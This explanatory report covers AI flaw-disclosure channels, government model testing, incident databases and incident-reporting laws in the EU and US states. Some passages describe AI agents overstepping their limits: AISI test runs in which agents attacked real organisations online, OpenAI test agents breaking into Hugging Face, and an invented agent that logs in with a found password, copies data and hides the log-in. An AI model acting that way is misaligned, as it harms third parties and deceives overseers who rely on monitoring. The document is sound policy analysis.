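Many AI companies give outsiders nowhere to report flaws. Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh took 264 AI vendors from product lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm. The sample includes developers of large models, makers of AI applications and sellers of data-science platforms. The researchers looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on its own site, in the standard file where websites list security contacts, through web searches and on the main bug-bounty platforms, which host programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports.

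The researchers found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36 per cent. Another 21 gave only a contact address or similar, about 16 per cent had a disclosure policy but offered no payment, and 40 per cent ran a bug bounty. Only 48 vendors, or 18 per cent, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Among model developers, only 8 per cent lacked a channel and about half mentioned AI. The researchers may have missed some channels, but they point out that someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

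For the vendors that did mention AI, they counted how often policies accepted or excluded each type of flaw. These are some of the results:

| Type of flaw | Times accepted | Times excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model itself | 9 | 1 |
| Tampering with training data | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
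| Jailbreaks (getting a model to break its maker's rules) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up content) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and the last row is based on only seven mentions, but the pattern makes sense. Vendors are much more willing to accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary break-ins or threaten their own intellectual property than complaints about what a model writes.

Vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws may still act on reports of them. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as silent on AI flaws, including Cursor, which patched its prompt injection flaw. Only seven vendors with a reporting channel refused AI reports outright. The data end in August 2025, when policies were changing quickly, so the share of vendors that mention AI is probably higher now.

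The researchers then compared the policies with 320 entries in the AI Incident Database involving vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 per cent of the incidents and misinformation 15 per cent, yet only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports about such content. Model theft and attacks with deliberately misleading inputs, which several large vendors cover in detail, each accounted for less than 10 per cent.

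Part of this mismatch may arise because the database relies heavily on news reports. Misinformation is usually made to attract attention, whereas a company can fix a security hole quietly and may never notice a theft. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that vendors cover the wrong risks, but it does show that people who encounter the most widely reported kinds of AI failure can seldom report them through a vendor's disclosure programme.

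### Why companies exclude behavioural flaws

Eight vendors in the study excluded some AI flaws because the flaws had no demonstrable security impact, seven because the behaviour was expected, five because others couldn't reliably reproduce the behaviour, four because the risk was low and two because the vendors couldn't patch the flaws.

Google's version of the argument from impact is that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. The argument holds for many jailbreaks, such as one that makes a chatbot rude. It fails when the output could help the user hurt other people, and some developers accept this. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The argument also fails when the output harms someone who relies on it,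 such as a patient with a discharge letter.

"Expected behaviour" is a weaker reason to reject a report. Engineers may expect a language model to make up facts now and then, but a hospital that buys a tool for writing medicine lists does not expect the tool to do so, and the maker needs to know how often it happens. Poor reproducibility is a good reason to send back a single screenshot, but not a report that gives a failure rate and the conditions that produced it.

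OpenAI objects that problems with a model's behaviour are not separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. This is a serious argument against paying for each one, because a jailbreak can have endless variants and a company might pay for hundreds of versions of one weakness. Security researchers similarly warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a shared reporting system.

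But a company can still read a report it declines to pay for. OpenAI and seven other vendors in the study take reports of AI problems through a separate form or address, without a reward. Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated channels for safety reports and monitoring of the trends, and don't argue that every harmful output belongs in a bug bounty. That seems right, because when there is no patch, early knowledge is more useful to customers, who may need to switch a feature off.

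A channel for reporting flaws also needs someone with the authority to act on the reports. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers before release and so has better access to them than most outsiders. He reports that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for changing safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. This is one group's experience, and FAR.AI has a stake in how developers treat outside testers, but an unknown researcher is unlikely to get a better response.

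### FLARE-AI, a common form for AI flaws

Participants at a 2024 workshop on outside evaluation of AI called for standardised flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better infrastructure for sharing reported flaws. A paper led by Shayne Longpre followed in 2025. In 2026, many of the same people released FLARE-AI, an attempt to build the reporting part. It is an open-source web form that produces one report and can send it to many recipients.

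Longpre and colleagues first examined the 12 existing reporting channels. The forms ranged from seven fields, for the channel OpenAI runs through the bounty platform Bugcrowd, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a project that collects attacks on AI systems. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Only Google and CERT/CC asked on their forms whether the reporter had already gone public or was about to, although recipients said they needed this information to decide what to handle first.

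They then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine from AI developers and 14 academics. Security researchers tested early versions by filing reports on real flaws they had already found.

FLARE-AI accepts flaws of every kind and sorts them with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

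The first two answers determine whether the user reports an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard, and which fields appear. The pharmacist who caught the wrong dose would answer no to both and file a hazard report without filling in anything about attackers. If the user answers yes to the third question, the form stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be a crime, even as evidence.

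A FLARE-AI report has six compulsory fields, and the longest version has about 30. Its categories of harm come from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents, and its categories of flaw come from lists kept by OWASP, a software security organisation. The code is open, so other groups can replace either set. The finished report is a structured file that other programs can read. It names the affected system in a fixed format and links it to the developer and version, so that software can suggest recipients and convert the report into the formats that CERT/CC, CISA and others use. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. Users can download the file and handle disclosure themselves, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases.

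One of those routes leads to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure. According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff there can check whether other vendors have the same flaw, contact them and issue a CVE identifier where one fits. This is a better way to work out whom to tell than a longer form would be, because professional coordinators do the work.

The consultation exposed conflicts that no form can fully resolve. Reporters wanted few questions, but recipients wanted enough detail to act. Recipients also preferred fixed categories that computers can sort, but new kinds of flaw often don't fit them, so many fields combine a menu with free text. Anonymous reporting protects people who fear retaliation, but it makes it harder to check their claims or agree on a publication date. FLARE-AI makes contact details optional but encourages people to give them. Academics pointed out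 that some faults, such as a model flattering its users, look trivial in one conversation but serious across millions. The form now rates severity separately for individuals and for society.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. The people they consulted came mainly from North America and Europe. The form also doesn't produce filings for regulators, so a company with a legal duty to report must still do so separately. Developers can also ignore a report, however well organised it is.

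### Legal protection for researchers

Testing another company's system can break its terms of use or the law, even when the tester means well. In the United States, the Copyright Office has exempted only some security research from the ban on bypassing digital locks. Many researchers therefore depend on a safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who look for flaws in good faith and follow its rules.

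Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 per cent of those that didn't. Roughly 54 of the 264 vendors, or one in five, had such a clause, counting vendors with no policy in the total. Other legal terms were often vague. About a third of the policies that didn't mention AI had a section on legal compliance, but three quarters of those sections named no specific law, so researchers have to work out what "all applicable laws" covers.

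A company can waive only its own legal claims, so a researcher who suspects that one attack works on five developers' models needs a promise from each developer to test them all safely. The flaws that affect the most products are therefore the riskiest to investigate. The wording of a reporting form can also matter. Longpre and colleagues changed the label "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" after hearing that the original implied the reporter was admitting wrongdoing.

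Some programmes also restrict what researchers can say afterwards. Gleave writes that to take part in the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, researchers have to be accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit findings for grading against criteria they can't see. They can't tell outsiders about a finding without the company's express consent. Secrecy is easier to defend for these flaws than for most, since publishing one could help somebody build a weapon. But researchers in these programmes give up the right to publish after a deadline, which normally puts pressure on a maker to act.

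## How agencies detect AI problems before anyone reports them

Outsiders who find a flaw in an AI model often have nowhere to report it, and some have signed away the right to discuss it. An agency that relied on them alone would learn of many problems late or never. Agencies can also test models themselves, follow the news, scan the internet for exposed software, and take complaints and tips from people who have no duty to report anything. AI companies monitor their own products, but their findings don't automatically reach a government.

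### Testing models before release

CAISI, the US testing centre at NIST, gets access to models through voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them, MeriTalk reported. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements cover evaluation before and after release, and the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

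Developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with weakened safeguards, or with none. A tester learns little about whether a model could help someone break into a network if the model refuses every question. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The results show officials what a model can do, and the developer may change the product in response, but the agreements describe such improvements as voluntary.

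The centre looks for a narrow set of dangers. Its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" its evaluations focus on. That remit gives its staff no reason to run a hospital's discharge tool on 20,000 made-up patient records. They might test the language model inside the tool without ever seeing a wrong dose. The centre is also small. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* put its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader.

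The centre has published little of what it finds since June 2026. White House officials told it that month to stop publishing assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Internal testing continued, and NIST (2026) still released an assessment in July of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

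The order, EO 14409, set up a second, secret testing process. A small group of national security officials builds a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides which models cross the threshold. The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the developers release them to selected "trusted partners". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. She wants federally funded research centres to check the evaluations, because they already have secure facilities and take no money from developers. The White House also finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework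 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Some of this secrecy may be justified. A published ranking of models by hacking ability would help hackers, and officials can persuade a developer to fix a model without telling anyone else. Liu's proposal would make errors in the tests easier to catch. But neither the proposal nor the order would share findings with a hospital deciding whether to keep using a product.

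### The British test runs of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before and after release, and in July 2026 one of its tests revealed a problem it was not designed to detect. Staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI agent tries to solve a hacking challenge. They ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions. The most serious attempts failed, and investigators found no resulting harm.

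Ten out of 122 is about 8 per cent, but this figure can't be used to estimate how often AI agents misbehave in general. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It does this to measure the most a model can do, and the developers don't sell the models in that configuration. In a number of runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed.

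The 8 per cent also depends on which models AISI happened to run most. The published counts allow a rough breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The figure would have been about 1 per cent (1 in 79) if AISI had left out Mythos 5, and 21 per cent if it had tested only Mythos 5. Even if the 43 Mythos 5 runs had been independent, the true rate for this one task could plausibly lie anywhere between 11 and 35 per cent. They were not independent, because some agents used what earlier ones had left online. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained episode.

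Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* likewise warns against treating the numbers as a failure rate for commercial products. An ordinary product has its filters on and few of its users set it hacking challenges, so its rate would be lower, but nobody can work out from these runs by how much. The runs do show that such behaviour is possible without anyone asking for it, which is a good reason to look for it elsewhere.

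The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, as AISI had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran. AISI acknowledged that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. Staff reviewed all 122 runs only after the alert, first with automated scans of the transcripts and then through expert reading.

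A record of only whether each agent solved the challenge would have shown none of this. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, similarly told AP that a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the correct flight will miss a serious mistake made along the way. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed, and is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls. Other laboratories that score only the outcome may also have missed incidents.

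### Collecting cases from the news

Government tests cover a few models and dangers, while the two best-known collections of AI incidents cover any product and almost any harm, if someone has written about it publicly.

The OECD's monitor sorts news stories automatically, while the AI Incident Database relies more on members of the public to submit cases and on editors to check them. The database runs a leaderboard of contributors to get more submissions, as Sidhu and colleagues note, so one enthusiastic volunteer can raise its incident count.

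An entry describes something that went wrong and links to the news coverage. That can be enough for an agency to start an inquiry, particularly if several stories about one product appear in a week. But the warning comes late, usually after somebody has been hurt and a journalist has heard about it. Failures in private tests don't appear unless the tester publishes them, as AISI did. Problems that a company quietly settles with a customer don't appear either.

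Incomplete labelling also makes incidents harder to find. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, some for the type of harm and others for the technical cause, but Sidhu and colleagues found that none had been applied to every entry. A search for physical injuries therefore misses any that nobody has labelled as such.

It is tempting to use the annual totals as a measure of how dangerous AI is becoming. The number of entries about a product is roughly a product of four things:

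entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms that reach the press × share of those that the database collects

Suppose that the discharge tool spreads to more hospitals, its maker improves it, and journalists become more interested in medical AI. For simplicity, assume the database collects every published case. Of the three changes, only the maker's improvements concern how safe the product is.

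| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Letters written | 1 million | 3 million |
| Harmful errors | 1 in 10,000 letters | 1 in 20,000 letters |
| Patients harmed | 100 | 150 |
| Share of cases that reach the press | 4% | 8% |
| Database entries | 4 | 12 |

The tool has become twice as safe per letter, but 50% more patients have been harmed and the database has three times as many entries. A reader who saw only the number of entries could not rule out that the tool had become three times as dangerous. The count could also fall while the tool got worse, if journalists lost interest in the subject.

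The press followed AI failures closely in the summer of 2026, after a series of widely covered incidents with agents. Any rise in the number of incidents in the databases during those months probably reflects both that attention and real events, and the totals don't show how much comes from each.

To compute a rate, an analyst needs to know how often people used the product, and AI companies rarely publish this in a usable form. The total number of users would not be enough, because a million people asking for recipes run very different risks from a million clinicians writing discharge letters. The analyst would also need a rule for counting incidents, since the British runs could count as one, ten or nineteen. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many.

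The collections are still good evidence that a kind of failure happens, but poor evidence of how often it happens or whether it is getting more common.

### Scanning the internet for exposed software

Some AI software runs on the customer's own server, which anyone can find if it is reachable from the internet. A scanner sends a harmless request to a very large number of internet addresses and records the replies. Many programs reply with a login page, certificate or version number that identifies them, and the scanner matches these details to known products. Censys found more than 500 exposed Langflow servers this way in April 2025.

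For a new vulnerability, a scan is the quickest way to estimate how many organisations are at risk, and it needs no cooperation from them. It also produces a list of IP addresses, which is more useful to a CERT than a total because it can try to contact the owners. Reaching them can be slow when an address belongs to a cloud company that rents it to somebody else. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre partly avoids this problem with Early Warning, a free service that organisations sign up for in advance. After its own incident, AISI urged organisations of all kinds to sign up.

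A scan can find an exposed server without showing whether it is vulnerable. Some programs hide their version, and the scanner might have to exploit a flaw to confirm it exists, which could be illegal. Servers behind a firewall don't respond to scans. A scan also can't count the users of an AI service that runs entirely on the developer's computers, or detect how a model behaves. It might reveal that a hospital had left its discharge tool open to the internet, but it wouldn't reveal that a tool behind a secure login page was writing wrong doses.

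### Complaints and whistleblowers in the European Union

An agency needs to hear from people who have seen behaviour in order to learn about it. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began enforcing the EU's AI Act on 2 August 2026 and opened three channels for these people to report what they have seen. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes who can use each channel.

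| Channel | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | Suspected violations by providers or users of AI systems under the Office's authority | No |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems within the Office's remit | Inside knowledge of a danger to rights, health or public trust | Yes |
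| Downstream complaints | Companies that build a system on somebody else's general-purpose model | Suspected breaches of the model provider's duties | No |

The whistleblower tool is the most likely to reveal something no other channel could. An engineer who knows that her employer has hidden a failed safety test can report it in any EU language through a secure inbox, then answer the Office's questions there without giving her name. Her answers make the anonymous tip much easier to check. But if she works on a small team, the details that make her tip credible may also identify her, and the software can't prevent that.

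The downstream channel suits a company like the maker of the discharge tool. If the developer of the underlying model withheld information that the law required it to provide, the tool's maker could send the Office a signed form with a reasoned argument and any evidence it had. It might hesitate, because it would be formally accusing, under its own name, a supplier it depends on.

The pharmacist could use only the complaints tool. She would have to give her identity and contact details and say what happened and where. The Office would issue a reference number, review her complaint in confidence and, if it saw fit, forward it to a national authority. But the tool is for reporting suspected violations of the AI Act, and she may not know whether the wrong dose she saw involved breaking any law.

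The three channels are even less suited to an independent researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in a general-purpose model. The complaints tool doesn't cover model providers' duties, and the researcher neither works for the provider nor builds products on its model. The channels are mainly for enforcing the law. An agency that wants early warning of flaws also needs a place where people can describe a problem without accusing anyone.

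### What companies' own monitors catch

Companies are in the best position to see how their products behave. Sidhu and colleagues describe three layers of automatic checks at AI providers. Fast classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise prohibited content, screen what users type and what the model answers. Slower, more thorough classifiers then re-examine the conversations the first layer flagged. The third layer periodically checks pooled logs for failures the real-time filters missed.

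These layers work best for problems that the company has already thought of. They also create a lot of alerts for staff to check, and the logs they need raise privacy concerns. When a customer builds a product on a company's model, the evidence may be split between the two firms, and neither can see all of it.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents. The study used records from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models and sells access to them. It covered hundreds of thousands of incidents, including every closed incident linked to a generative AI service and others whose titles contained words such as "GPT" or "LLM". For comparison, it used an equal number of incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services.

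| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors detected | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

False alarms don't explain the gap, because excluding them raises people's share only slightly, to about 39 per cent of genuine AI incidents.

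This is partly because the AI services and their monitors were immature. Nearly 46 per cent of the services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors caught, against 74 for other services. The share may well have fallen since early 2024 as these tools improved.

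The 38 per cent figure is often useful but easy to overinterpret. It includes problems found by Microsoft's own engineers as well as its customers, so it isn't the share found by outsiders. The records also leave out any incident that nobody noticed. The recorded incidents were mostly reliability failures. Among the serious incidents examined in detail, about half involved slow or failing services, and 36 per cent involved something that would not deploy. Only 14.5 per cent were cases in which the service appeared to work but produced bad output, including content filter malfunctions.

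The incidents in that last group are the most similar to a wrong dose. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4 per cent of a service's calls fail within an hour, but a letter with a misplaced decimal point would count as a successful call. Chen and colleagues note that users often identify and report incidents in this group, though they don't give a separate percentage.

The study also shows that a rise in incidents doesn't necessarily mean a service has become less reliable. After GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the volume of AI incidents at Microsoft rose to nearly ten times its level in the GPT-3.5 period, which the researchers attribute to the millions of users the GPT models attracted. Microsoft's policy kept the actual numbers out of the paper, so nobody outside the company can check whether the services became more or less reliable per request. An agency that wants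 the numbers has to ask Microsoft or rely on a law that compels the company to provide them.

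## Which laws require AI companies to report incidents

No AI law required Microsoft to report the incidents in that study when they happened. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require certain AI companies to report some incidents, mostly those that have already done serious harm. None of these laws would require anyone to report a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time.

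### High-risk systems in the European Union

*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it happened. The provider is usually the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or ranks emergency calls, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

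A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

According to the law firm Hunton, the European Commission's draft guidance gives misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as examples of an incident or malfunction. Each is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the four results.

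The provider must report as soon as it has established that its system caused the harm, or that this is reasonably likely. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. At the latest, it must report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries), 10 days for a death and 15 days for everything else.

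The outer limit for reporting runs from the day the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" (the organisation using the system) becomes aware of the incident. Suppose that software ranks an emergency call too low and the caller dies. On 4 March the ambulance service works out what happened, but it doesn't tell the software's provider until 9 March. If the ten days began on 4 March, the provider has five left. A cautious provider would therefore require immediate notice from deployers in its contracts.

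The provider can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authority, it must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later analysis of the cause. This rule is sensible for AI because a company can replace a faulty model on its own servers in minutes and destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. After receiving the report, the authority has seven days to take appropriate measures under EU product-safety law, which can include a recall. It must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it acts. Article 73 itself does not require anyone to warn other users of the system.

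For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. If the hospital's discharge tool counted as a medical device, its maker would report an overdose under medical device rules instead.

Article 73 probably doesn't require anyone to report incidents yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the test for which systems are high-risk is in the part of the Act that was postponed. Until that test applies, a company can reasonably argue that it doesn't provide a high-risk system in the legal sense.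 One could also argue that the reporting duty began on time, because Article 73 is in a different chapter from the rules for building and selling high-risk systems. The first reading seems better, and it leaves Article 73 without practical effect until December 2027.

The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission was still taking comments on a draft until 7 November 2025 and appears not to have issued a final version. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final version to apply from August 2026. Providers can use the draft and its reporting template to prepare.

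### The most capable general-purpose models

A separate duty, now in force, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 55 requires the model's provider to track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

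Article 55 sets no number of days. The deadlines come from the Code of Practice, a document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the time limits for a first report:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of a model's weights (its parameters) out of the company
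- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The developer then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The five-day limit matters most for AI agents. The Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cyberattacks, so an attack that did little damage might not meet it. The Code still requires a report if the breach itself is serious. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that it has no such duty, but it would still have to show the AI Office that it complies with Article 55 in another adequate way. The Commission can fine a provider that breaches its duties up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

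### California's SB 53

California's law, Senate Bill 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the EU's reporting duty can cover models that California's does not.

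Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", and Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

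A catastrophic risk involves a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example through a cyberattack. The only incident developers must report before anyone has come to harm is a model deceiving its developer, unless this happens during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. If a thief copied an entire frontier model, this law would not require the developer to report the theft until somebody was injured or a catastrophic risk materialised.

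A frontier developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but don't face the penalty.

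The California Legislature exempted individual incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders will learn little from them. From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report with anonymised and combined information about incidents and send it to the legislature and the governor. This report should provide the first official count of incidents. The office must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Few companies have trained models this large, so a detailed description of an incident could easily identify the developer even without a name, and the first annual report may therefore contain little more than totals.

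Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers also send Cal OES a summary of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office could learn about a danger from these summaries before an incident, but they cover only what the company chose to assess.

### New York, Illinois and other jurisdictions

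New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version covered only incidents tied to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the final version uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. Its reporting deadline is shorter than California's. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred, and that fines would be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

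Illinois passed Senate Bill 315 in 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the other two states' laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The bill's main addition is a requirement for outside safety auditors, the first in the country according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor could help with reporting by catching incidents that a company might miss or too readily judge to be below the threshold.

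The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to report incidents. Existing federal reporting rules cover some products that contain AI, including cars and medical devices, and listed companies must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to investors. The California Legislature prepared for a general federal law by allowing Cal OES to recognise a federal reporting standard at least as strict as the state's, which companies could then follow instead.

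In Asia, the closest duties come from cybersecurity law and broader AI rules. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure, whether or not AI was involved. China's generative AI rules also require providers to report illegal content they discover. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies with the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents and to submit the results to a ministry. This requirement informs the ministry about a company's preparations but sets no deadline for reporting each incident.

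The main AI-specific duties with known deadlines compare as follows.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | To whom | First report due | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (probably no practical effect until December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | Market surveillance authority where it happened | 2, 10 or 15 days | Set by each member state |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
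| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Cal OES | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | California's definition | New York State | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

### One event under every definition

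In an invented case, a company in Marseille asks an AI agent to find cheap freight for a shipment. The agent runs on a publicly available model that a large Californian developer trained with more than 10^26 operations. The agent finds a password that an employee of a Dutch freight firm has left in a public file. Without being told to, it uses the password to log in to the firm's order system and copy the confidential price list. The developer's monitoring flags the log-in the next morning. Nobody is hurt, but the freight firm spends €40,000 on checking its systems and changing passwords.

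The OECD would probably call this an incident, because the freight firm has lost money and copying the price list may have violated its legal rights. If the agent had logged in and left immediately, the OECD might call it a hazard. The AI Incident Database would probably accept it once someone published an account. It also fits the US agencies' term "control incident", since nobody told the agent to log in or copy anything. However, none of these definitions requires the developer to report it to anyone.

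Article 73 doesn't apply, because looking for cheap freight is not a high-risk use. The Code of Practice probably does, because an agent has broken into another company's system. If the breach counts as serious, a developer that has signed the Code must report it to the AI Office within five days. It is debatable whether the loss of €40,000 and a price list makes the breach serious.

In California the developer has no duty to report, because nobody stole the model's weights, nobody died or was injured, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the agent didn't deceive its developer. The developer won't have to report in New York either when that state's law takes effect, since it uses the same definition. The same is probably true in Illinois.

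Small changes to the story alter the result:

| What else happens | Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Report within 5 days, if the breach is serious | No report |
| The break-in stops cargo handling at a port for a week | Within 2 days if the disruption counts as irreversible, otherwise 5 | No report, unless a catastrophic risk has materialised |
| It sets off a crane that breaks a worker's foot | Within 5 days, because of the breach | Report within 15 days, if the developer had lost control of the model |
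| The agent hides the log-in from its developer | Within 5 days | Report within 15 days, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

As the third row shows, whether SB 53 requires a report can depend on chance. The agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is standing near the crane, but the developer has to report the event only if someone is injured.

The freight firm might have its own reporting duties. If the order system held personal data, for example, EU data-protection law would generally require the firm to notify the authority within 72 hours, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. But the firm may not know that an AI agent was responsible, and only the developer can explain why the agent acted as it did.

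In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), told a state hearing the next month that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators instead.

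### Whether to lower the threshold

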